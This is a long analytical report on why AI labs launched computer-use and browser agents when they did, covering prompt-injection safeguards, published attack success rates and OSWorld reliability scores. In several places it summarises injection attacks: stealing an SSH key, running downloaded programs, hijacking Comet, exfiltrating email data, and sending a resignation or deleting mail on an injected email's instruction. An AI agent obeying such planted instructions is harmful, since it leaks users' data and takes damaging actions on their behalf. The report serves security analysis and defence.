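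OpenAI therefore launched Operator once it had at least one safeguard against each serious case it knew of, without waiting for a model that could reliably resist injection. It limited the release to a small group so that it could watch for other cases. The system card contains no maximum attack rate that the model had to meet. OpenAI called resistance to such attacks "still an open research problem" and expected adversaries to invent new ones. *ChatGPT Operator* (Willison, 2025) reported that by 17 February the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found injections that got past Operator's safeguards.

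OpenAI could not realistically have waited for a complete solution to prompt injection before launching Operator. Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that, 11 months after the launch, OpenAI thought the industry might never fully solve the problem. Any launch date meant accepting some risk that safeguards had not removed. OpenAI could have launched in November with a little more risk or waited until the summer to reduce it further.

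The fall from 62% to 23% shows that OpenAI did substantial work on injection before the launch. But the system card gives no dates for the earlier versions, so it's unclear whether this work delayed the launch. If the 62% version could already shop and fill in forms competently in October, OpenAI held back a working product for safety. If OpenAI was still teaching the agent to use websites while another group worked on injection, the safety work may not have delayed the launch at all.

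### Anthropic's case for going early

Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early was the safer choice. Its AI Safety Levels require stricter safeguards as a model's potential for catastrophic harm rises. Anthropic reasoned that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, and it found in testing that the new Claude still needed only Level 2 safeguards. Some future model would need Level 3 or 4, and the ability to operate a computer might make that model more dangerous. Anthropic judged it "likely better" to introduce the ability early and start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high".

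Outside reactions were mixed. Sherwood News said Anthropic had released a tool before fully understanding how people could misuse it. thezvi called Anthropic's position reasonable, since advanced models were always going to use computers and many people won't believe an AI can do something until they see it, but was "terrified of prompt injection" as a potential user.

These two reactions are compatible because safety levels and prompt injection concern different dangers. The levels track whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The harm from an injection depends mostly on what the agent can access, as Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher quoted by thezvi, pointed out at the time. This applies to Level 2 and Level 4 models alike. In October 2024, agents posed little risk to humanity as a whole, but an injection could still do serious harm to a person whose agent was logged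 into a bank.

The argument also doesn't justify releasing computer use in October rather than January. It gives a reason to release the feature before models need Level 3 safeguards, but Anthropic could have spent three more months on a monitor like Operator's and still released the feature on a Level 2 model, unless it expected a Level 3 model within that time. October was the better choice only if Anthropic would learn more from three months of public use than from three months of further testing, and if that difference outweighed any harm in the meantime.

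Anthropic also had a commercial reason. It said in its launch announcement that it was releasing the feature early to get feedback from developers, and feedback improves a product as well as its safety. Nearcyan, the user who bought lunch, guessed that Anthropic's likely motives included competition, money and getting outsiders to test the model's defences. Nearcyan also doubted that Anthropic meant people to use the feature seriously yet.

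### Who bore the early risk

The risk of Anthropic's early release fell on developers and on the customers of whatever they built. Developers were a fairly suitable first group because they could run Claude in a container with nothing valuable inside and had to read technical documentation to use it. Willison noted that the documentation warned about prompt injection in a big red box. The agent was also slow and made many mistakes, which discouraged people from trusting it with anything important.

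But Anthropic could not make developers follow its advice on their own computers. In its documentation, it also asked developers to tell their customers about the risks and get their consent before turning on computer use. Those customers hadn't chosen to test an experimental model, and a consent box gives little protection to someone who has never heard of prompt injection.

OpenAI released Operator to people who probably knew less about the risk than Anthropic's developers did, and it gave them more protection. It also took on more of the blame for anything that went wrong. Anthropic could point to the warning in the red box if Claude leaked a password from a developer's laptop, whereas a leak from Operator would have happened in OpenAI's browser, on OpenAI's servers, to a customer paying $200 a month. OpenAI therefore had more reason to finish its safeguards before launching, even if both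 companies held the same views about injection.

### Did early release teach what Anthropic hoped?

Outsiders quickly found weaknesses in Claude computer use. On launch day, Ladish's team found a way to steal an SSH key, a credential for logging into other computers. Rehberger soon showed that a plain instruction on a web page could get Claude to download and run an attacker's program. These results did Anthropic no harm, and they showed developers that the warnings were serious.

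Anthropic learned less from them than one might expect, because it had already warned that Claude would sometimes follow instructions on web pages. Early release is only worth its risks if it reveals things that private testing would miss. In its launch post, Anthropic offers developers a feedback form and promises continual improvement, but doesn't say what it hoped to learn or how it would know when it had learned enough.

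OpenAI's experience suggests that labs can learn a good deal from private testing. The session that exposed the gap in Operator's monitor took place before the public had access, and OpenAI closed the gap the next day. In a later post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI reported that its internal automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks, had found a new class of injections. Atlas had already been released by then, but the search did not depend on public use.

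Outside researchers made other discoveries. OpenAI describes an injection they reported in 2025, which used a fake notice about employee records to get ChatGPT to send out personal details from a user's email. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's trials. OpenAI also carried lessons from one release to the next. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) presents the agent's safeguards as an expansion of the controls from Operator's research preview.

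Labs can also learn things from public use that they can't learn from hired testers. OpenAI's testers had to avoid causing real harm, and they couldn't show which accounts customers would connect or how soon they would stop reading the warnings. Anthropic was probably right that a lab has to release an agent to learn these things. But a lab could also learn most of them from a small release with enforced safeguards, like Operator's, so the value of learning early only weakly justifies Anthropic's lighter protections.

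### One worry and two launch dates

Both companies worried about prompt injection, so that worry alone can't explain why Anthropic launched three months before OpenAI. Part of the gap came from the kind of product each company released. Anthropic could release a developer tool with warnings attached, while OpenAI had to build isolation, approvals and monitoring into a consumer product before anyone could use it. That would have delayed Operator even if OpenAI had been no more cautious than Anthropic. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's API version came 20 weeks after Anthropic's. Either OpenAI was more worried about giving agents control of whole computers, or its model was ready later.

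Each lab's caution seems to have depended on the product and its customers at the time, and neither was consistently the more careful. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, while OpenAI did not. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the reverse in September 2026, when OpenAI was becoming more cautious and Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about how often they refused requests.

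If Operator was otherwise finished when OpenAI's leaders announced the January date on 13 November, fear of prompt injection could have delayed its release by at most the ten weeks that followed. The description "nearest completion" suggests that Operator was still unfinished, so fear of injection probably caused less than ten weeks of delay and may have caused none. Caution may also explain why developers waited about six more weeks for the API. Operator came two years after MultiOn's browser extension, but neither the staff accounts nor the system card suggests that fear of injection held OpenAI back in 2023 or early 2024. There is much stronger evidence that injection influenced how OpenAI released Operator. The company kept the browser on its own servers, limited access to a small group and made users approve what the agent did.

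## Did the labs' later agents carry more safeguards than the startup products before them?

If the labs spent their extra months on safety, their agents should have had better protection than the startup products that came first. One comparison is between Manus, made by the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, and ChatGPT agent, which followed about four months later, in July 2025. Another is between Perplexity's Comet browser, released on 9 July 2025, and the labs' later browser agents: Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Google's agent in Chrome.

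The labs' later agents had more safeguards than the earlier startup products, or at least more publicly documented ones. But a large company that trains its own models would probably build more safeguards than a small one even if both launched on the same day. The extra safeguards support the explanation that labs launched later out of caution only if the labs built them during the delay.

### Manus and ChatGPT agent

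Butterfly Effect disclosed very little about how it protected Manus's users. Fortune (2025) noted that the company published no detailed papers with the release. Staufer and colleagues later looked for public information on eight safety topics for each agent in their index, and for Manus they found it on only one. The company may have had protections it never described.

Access to Manus was more restricted than access to ChatGPT agent. Dataconomy (2025) described Manus as in a closed beta, while OpenAI opened ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers. But the restriction may not have been a safeguard, since the startup had raised little more than 10 million dollars and may have been unable to serve everyone who wanted an account.

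OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT agent on launch day. Unlike Operator, its predecessor, the agent could run code in a terminal (a text window for commands) and read files from services such as Google Drive, so OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could do more damage. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so that attackers could not extract it, and limited the terminal's internet access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. It also trained the agent to refuse gambling, purchases of regulated goods and transfers between financial accounts.

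OpenAI kept Operator's confirmations and watch mode. In its tests, the agent asked for approval in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every case involving a financial transaction.

The system card also compared the agent's resistance to prompt injection with that of two versions of Operator, one running on GPT-4o and one on the newer o3. The figures are the share of attacks each model resisted without help from monitors or confirmations.

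| Test in the visual browser | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring stray instructions but slightly worse at protecting data. When an attack required the agent to look up private information and send it out, ChatGPT agent complied a third of the time, compared with a quarter for Operator on o3. It also refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, down from 98%.

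Meanwhile, OpenAI made its agent available to many more people. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists the product on plans starting at $20 a month, whereas Operator had launched at $200. If caution explained the timing, we would expect access to widen as safeguards did better in tests, but these results were mixed. The other layers of protection may have made up for the model's weaknesses, but OpenAI published no attack success rate for the whole system.

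The dates further weaken the argument that the labs launched later out of caution. OpenAI had already built confirmations, watch mode and a prompt injection monitor for Operator in January, two months before Manus appeared. At most, the delay between Manus and ChatGPT agent gave OpenAI time to add the protections that were new in July, such as the terminal restrictions and further training against prompt injection.

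### The biology rating

OpenAI took one clearly precautionary step with ChatGPT agent: it rated the model High in biology and applied the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for risks of severe harm, a model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a severe biological threat. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to that threshold, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it even if no single one looked important.

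Outside testing gave some reason for concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On SecureBio's hard virology questions, which o3 also usually failed, the agent did no better than o3.

A company indifferent to safety would have had little reason to accept these obligations before the evidence required them. But the biological risk comes from users who want to do harm, while the main danger of an agent with access to a mailbox is that somebody robs a well-meaning user. OpenAI's caution about biology is therefore little evidence of how much prompt injection risk it would tolerate. The system card also contains no sign that the biology work delayed the launch.

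### The flaws in Comet

Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it for prompt injection. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques it found that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Perplexity may have fixed these problems before the launch, but it must have known that its browser was open to this kind of attack.

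On 25 July, 16 days after Comet's release, researchers at the browser company Brave reported to Perplexity that a malicious web page could take over the assistant and use it to get into other accounts the user was logged in to. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Perplexity made an incomplete fix within two days. A second fix seemed to work on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later, but then found that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. In October, Brave reported another injection flaw in Comet and one in Fellou, a different startup's browser (Willison, 2025).

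Tom's Hardware also covered tests by the security company Guardio, in which Comet bought a watch from a fake shop and treated an obvious phishing email as genuine. Brave was developing its own browsing agent and stood to gain from bad publicity about a rival. But Perplexity acknowledged the July flaw, and Guardio and Trail of Bits independently found related weaknesses.

Perplexity added protections over the following months. By November it required the user's permission before Comet logged in to a site or completed a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. It also developed BrowseSafe, a defence against injected instructions, which The Decoder presented as a response to the dangers Brave's discovery had exposed.

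### How the browser agents compared

The table shows each browser agent as it was at launch, except where it gives a later date. Google's column describes the design it published in December 2025, before the wide release.

| | Comet | Claude for Chrome | Atlas agent mode | Agent in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Premium subscribers | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac | Preview |
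| Needed the user's approval | No approval step found by the AI Agent Index; logins and purchases by November | Publishing, purchases, sharing personal data | Many important actions; user had to watch on some sensitive sites | Banking and medical sites, password sign-ins, purchases, messages |
| Blocked | No list found | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites | Running code, downloading files, using saved passwords | Sites unrelated to the task |
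| Published attack success rate | None | 11.2% | None | None |
| Safety documentation | No evaluation results found | Test results in the launch post | Reference to ChatGPT agent's July system card | Detailed design, before wide release |

In its *Comet* entry, the AI Agent Index reports finding no situation in which Comet asked for approval, but this does not establish that Comet never did. It also reports that Perplexity ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

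All three labs required approval for purchases from the start, while Perplexity appears to have added that requirement about four months after launch. This is a real difference in protection, and Perplexity's small size doesn't excuse it, because asking before a purchase doesn't require a better model or a large security team.

### Anthropic's pilot and its test results

Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is the clearest case of a lab holding back a browser agent to make it safer. Anthropic said in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. It opened the pilot to 1,000 volunteers from a waitlist and asked for people whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

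Anthropic had tested the extension on 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in an autonomous mode that asked for fewer approvals. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email supposedly from the employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's messages without checking. The new safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%. In a smaller set of four attack types that exploit browser features, they cut it from 35.7% to zero.

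Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product should be released without complete protection. In Anthropic's defense, it had tested the riskier mode and released the extension to very few people. But it also disclosed that its existing computer use feature, which developers had been able to use for ten months, had a higher failure rate. It seems to have held the consumer product to a higher standard than the developer tool.

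On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and said better resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. By then it had a harder test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and got 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic published the attacker's success rates against the model with no safeguards around it, with the pilot's safeguards, and with the improved safeguards.

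| Model | Model alone | Pilot safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These results help to separate caution from model immaturity as reasons for delaying wider access. Most of the improvement came from three months of work on defences, such as classifiers that scan web content for hidden instructions. Anthropic also released a new model, Opus 4.5, at about the time it widened access, but replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 under the pilot's safeguards would have reduced the rate only from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and changing the safeguards reduced it to 2.0%.

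A success rate of 1.4% per attack is still high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent and a defence that stops one version of an attack will often stop the next. Anthropic itself wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

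A harder test later also made the November result look less impressive. Anthropic opened the beta to its other paid plans on 18 December and made the browser extension generally available in 2026. By then no attack in its original evaluation succeeded against its newest models, so it replaced that evaluation with one that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, failed 16.7% of the time on the new evaluation. With the latest safeguards, the rate was zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5.

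The same model with safeguards from the same period therefore scored 1.4% on one test and 16.7% on another. Published attack rates are useful for comparing versions of a product on the same test, but they can't show that Claude for Chrome was safer than Atlas or Comet, whose developers published no comparable figure at launch. They also make Anthropic, the most open company, look the worst, because only Anthropic had published a number for critics to attack.

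### Atlas and the missing explanation

OpenAI was much less restrictive with Atlas. It released the browser worldwide on macOS on 21 October 2025, including to free users, and gave agent mode to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers the same day. Agent mode was labelled a preview but had no waitlist.

Atlas also lacked a protection that Operator and ChatGPT agent had. Those agents worked in a separate browser on OpenAI's computers. The agent in Atlas worked in the user's own browser, where the user might already be logged in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode that kept the agent away from those accounts. In either mode, the agent could not open other programs on the computer or read saved passwords.

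OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data and that the company's safeguards would not stop every attack. It referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card from July for OpenAI's work on such attacks. That card contained no tests of an agent working in the customer's own logged-in browser, which was the main new risk.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gave a fuller account on X the next day, describing red-teaming, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems for detecting and blocking attacks. Stuckey recommended using logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

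Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed OpenAI's candour but objected that the company was leaving security decisions to ordinary users, most of whom cannot make them reliably. Willison also tried watch mode on GitHub and an online bank, but it did not seem to activate on either. Two sites are a small sample, and GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI had given financial institutions as its example of where watch mode would work.

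The one-day delay in publishing an explanation doesn't mean that OpenAI did the work in a day, and OpenAI later wrote that it had been building defences for browser agents long before Atlas. Still, a company that had postponed a launch for safety reasons would normally want customers to know how it had used the extra time, and OpenAI had published a detailed account with both Operator and ChatGPT agent. Launching Atlas without one suggests that the launch date mattered more to OpenAI than having the explanation ready.

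### Google's preview

By contrast, Google explained its safeguards before most people could use the product. *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (Gülen, 2025) reported on 9 December that Google had previewed the agent in September and planned to release it more widely in the coming months.

Chrome's design is meant to limit the damage if the model that reads web pages falls for a prompt injection. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that checks every proposed action against the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text hidden in the page can't reach it directly. If a shopping agent proposes opening the user's email, for example, the checking model can block that step.

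Google also limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, as determined by a component that web pages can't influence. In the full design, some of these sites are read-only, while the agent can also click and type on others. This makes it harder for a compromised agent to carry private data from one site to another. Google began with a simpler version that does not keep separate lists for reading and acting.

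Google offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. It measured attack success rates internally but did not publish them, so outsiders could judge the design but not how well it worked. Google explained its defences during a limited preview, which fits the caution explanation better than anything OpenAI did with Atlas, but doesn't show that the agent was otherwise ready for everyone in September.

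### OpenAI's December statement

In December 2025, two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. A cautious lab could therefore only wait until the risk left after safeguards was low enough to accept. OpenAI has not said what level of risk it considered acceptable for Atlas, so outsiders cannot check whether it waited to reach that level.

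OpenAI responded to prompt injection with layered defence and fast repair. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a prediction of the browser agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this prediction to improve the injection and repeats the cycle several times before settling on a final version.

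OpenAI then trains the browser agent against the attacks that worked and strengthens the surrounding safeguards. In one attack found this way, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version of the agent trained against such attacks.

OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives the company an advantage over criminals. OpenAI can also watch for attacks across all its customers and block a new one for everyone, which Willison considered a real benefit of a centralised service. But rapid patching doesn't protect customers who meet a new attack before OpenAI notices it. Willison also argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

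By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage from successful attacks. It wrote in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the best attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, and that filters usually missed them. It had added a check that detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. The check is close to Google's approach and protects the user even when the model has been fooled.

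### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* extends the comparison to 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates because they were widely used or commercially significant and were available to the public by 31 December 2025. For each agent, they looked for public information on eight safety topics, including guardrails, test results, outside testing, bug bounties and known incidents. 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty.

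Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics. Manus and an agent from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had information on one each. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

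Only four agents in the index had their own system cards, and all came from frontier labs. They were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The labs were not consistent, since Atlas was also in the index and had no card of its own. The other developers in the index include Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Alibaba, which have plenty of money for safety testing, so the gap is not simply between labs and startups.

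The index measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. It lists no outside testing of Comet, although the security firm Trail of Bits had tested the browser before its launch. Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, the day the university announced the index's findings. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index is good evidence that the labs were more open than Perplexity and Butterfly Effect, but weaker evidence that they tested more.

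Staufer and colleagues observe that the labs' published safety reports concentrate on catastrophic risks and on whether models behave as intended. A long system card can therefore cover biological weapons in detail but include little about how likely the agent is to leak a customer's email.

### Did the delay produce the safeguards?

Some of the labs' extra protection came from their ability to train their own models to resist prompt injections. A startup that relies on someone else's model has to depend mostly on filters and restrictions around it. The labs would have had this advantage regardless of when they launched their agents.

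Launching later also let the labs learn from Comet. Sahib, one of the Brave researchers, writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. Brave had published them in August, before Atlas launched in October. A lab that was late for a reason other than caution, such as a shortage of engineers, would have learned the same lessons, so we should expect better safeguards in almost any later product.

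The 47 days between Comet and the Claude for Chrome pilot were too short to explain much of Anthropic's protection, and the company had been working on prompt injection since at least its computer use release. It showed caution after the pilot began, keeping most subscribers waiting for 16 weeks while it improved the safeguards and measured the results. Google may have been doing something similar in the autumn, but it published no test results to confirm this. OpenAI released Atlas 15 weeks after Comet, and there is no comparable evidence that it held back a finished browser to make it safer.

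## Were the models too unreliable to ship earlier?

For most of 2023 and 2024, the labs' models could barely operate a computer, and fear of harm can't delay an agent that doesn't work yet. The clearest evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark that measures how often an agent completes tasks on real desktop software. Scores were very low before the labs' first launches and rose sharply afterwards. But startups were releasing agents during the same period, often on the labs' own models, so low reliability explains less of the labs' delay than the scores suggest.

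### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks that use ordinary software such as the Chrome browser, LibreOffice spreadsheets and the Thunderbird mail program. Each task begins on a virtual machine with certain files and windows already open. The agent receives an instruction and a view of the screen, replies with a mouse or keyboard action, and gets a new view. This continues until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then inspects the machine to check, for example, whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser if the task was to delete them. Thirty of the tasks can't be done, and the agent passes those only by declaring them impossible.

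Xie and colleagues gave the same tasks to computer science students who hadn't used the software before. The students completed 72.36% of them, with a median time of just under two minutes. Labs often quote this completion rate as human performance, but someone who works in spreadsheets every day would probably do better.

In April 2024 the best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks using a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. No model that worked from screenshots alone completed more than 6%.

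### Scores at each launch

The table shows how a leading model scored around the time of each launch. The first three scores come from the original OSWorld benchmark, and the others come from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version.

| Date | Model | Tasks completed | Agents launched around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, with a text list of screen elements | 12.2% | None |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Claude computer use |
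| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Operator |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | ChatGPT agent; Claude for Chrome pilot in August |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | ChatGPT Atlas |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | None |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Grok Bot; Muse and Dots in September |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because the test conditions varied. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists the developer version of Operator's model at 31.3%, while OpenAI reported 38.1% at launch. The model also completed more tasks when it was allowed more steps, with 26.0% completed at a limit of 15 steps and 31.3% at a limit of 50.

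The labs' first two launches brought clear improvements. Anthropic reported a score of 14.9% for Claude, against 7.7% for the next-best model that worked from screenshots. Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1%, against a previous best of 22.0%. That previous best was also Claude's, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, so the advance between the two launches was smaller than it appears in the table.

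Both launches fit the prediction that a lab ships soon after reliability rises, but reliability rose partly because the labs had decided to build the product. Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer on just a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Getting there took a great deal of trial and error, so success wasn't guaranteed. Nobody knows what the models of early 2024 could have done if the labs had started this training a year sooner. A model may be unready because the lab was working on something else.

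ChatGPT agent also launched after a model upgrade. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had moved Operator from GPT-4o to a version of o3, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* reported better results on OSWorld and in user tests.

Unreliable models are a less convincing explanation for the timing of Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025. GPT-5.2, released about two months later, completed 47.3% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026, passing the students' score, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. A lab that was waiting for a reliable model would have launched its browser that spring. OSWorld covers much more than browsing, so it's an imperfect guide to how well Atlas worked, but the later improvement was so large that it's hard to argue OpenAI had waited until its models were ready.

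The launch dates of personal agents are consistent with labs waiting for more reliable models, but they don't establish it, because by 2026 the labs were releasing new models so often that almost any launch date would have fallen soon after one. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported that by June 2026, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored above 78%. Several of the labs' personal agents arrived two or three months later. OpenAI launched Dots less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, whose ability to use a computer it had promoted heavily, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

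### Short tasks and long ones

A personal agent has to handle tasks that take longer than two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal, matching receipts in an inbox to charges on a bank account. While it is working, a new email changes what the claim should include.

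Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the older, shorter tasks but only 20.6% of these newer, longer workflows. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed workflow. In an analysis by workflow length, no model completed a workflow longer than 163 minutes.

Scores on long tasks then rose quickly, though the labs now tend to quote results that give credit for unfinished work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial-credit scores on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The share of workflows a model completes can be much lower. On Steel's *OSWorld 2 Leaderboard*, the earlier Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but completed 41.7% of the workflows. Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run, so the 41.7% isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

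If reliability on long tasks matters most, the labs launched their personal agents as the models were becoming usable, and OpenClaw launched well before that. Model immaturity is therefore a more plausible explanation for the timing of the labs' personal agents than short-task scores alone would suggest.

### Why small errors matter

Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. If an agent takes the right action 95% of the time, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing a task that requires 20 correct actions. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

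| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% per step more than doubles the success rate on a 20-step task, so a model can seem useless for a long time and then become useful quite suddenly.

The formula roughly accounts for the drop in scores between the two versions of OSWorld. Leading agents took about 30 steps on the older tasks and completed 79% to 83% of them, which implies a success rate above 99% per step. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on the longer workflows. At the same success rate per step, an agent would complete 8% to 14% of tasks that long, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%.

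Some of that agreement is luck, because the agents' errors on long workflows mostly don't occur at a steady rate per step. *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived halfway through or guessed when they should have asked the user. Slips in clicking or typing made up a minority of the failures.

The assumption that agents never fix their mistakes is also wrong. Anthropic saw even its first computer-use model correct itself and try again. In the 95% example, an agent that caught and fixed half its errors would complete 60% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. But trying to fix a mistake can make things worse. In OpenAI's tests of Operator, text-editing errors sometimes compounded until the model had used up its time trying to fix them. Even the 2026 agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

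Agents also tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a test of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best setup solved 85.2% of them at least once in four tries, and 58.6% all four times. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, solved 73.7% on the first try. If every task had that same chance of success, the agent would have solved more than 99% at least once and only 30% every time. The actual results mean it could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

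Operator showed the same pattern when it launched. OpenAI published the results of repeated trials:

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a concert hall, with detailed hints about using the site | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall with fewer hints | 3 |
| Find an energy-efficient house within a budget | 3 |
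| Format text in an unfamiliar web editor | 4 |

A low average score therefore didn't rule out a useful product, because a lab could have released an agent for the tasks it did well and blocked or discouraged its use for the rest. The models of 2023 were weaker, though, and perhaps did too few tasks well to make a product.

### Operator's mistakes

Benchmarks score a harmless failure and a harmful one the same. OpenAI tested for harm separately by giving Operator's model, without safeguards, 100 tasks like those the company expected from customers, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within a few minutes.

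The other five errors were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. The model sent an email to the wrong person, twice wrongly removed labels from batches of emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery. The sample was small, so the true rate of such errors could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

OpenAI estimated that Operator's requests for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the reduction is the same for the more serious errors, about one task in 200 would still produce one. Someone who gave the agent five tasks a day would encounter such an error about every 40 days.

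The estimate also seems to assume attentive users, since a confirmation doesn't protect someone who approves an email without checking the address. Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time it should have, so a 90% reduction requires the user to notice nearly every mistake that appears in a confirmation.

Five serious errors in 100 tasks is a good reason not to let an agent work unsupervised, but a weaker reason not to release it, because supervision can partly make up for an unreliable model. A lab could have launched a worse agent earlier and made users approve more of its actions. The agent would have been tedious to use, but users could have been fairly safe from its mistakes.

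### How customers responded to ChatGPT agent

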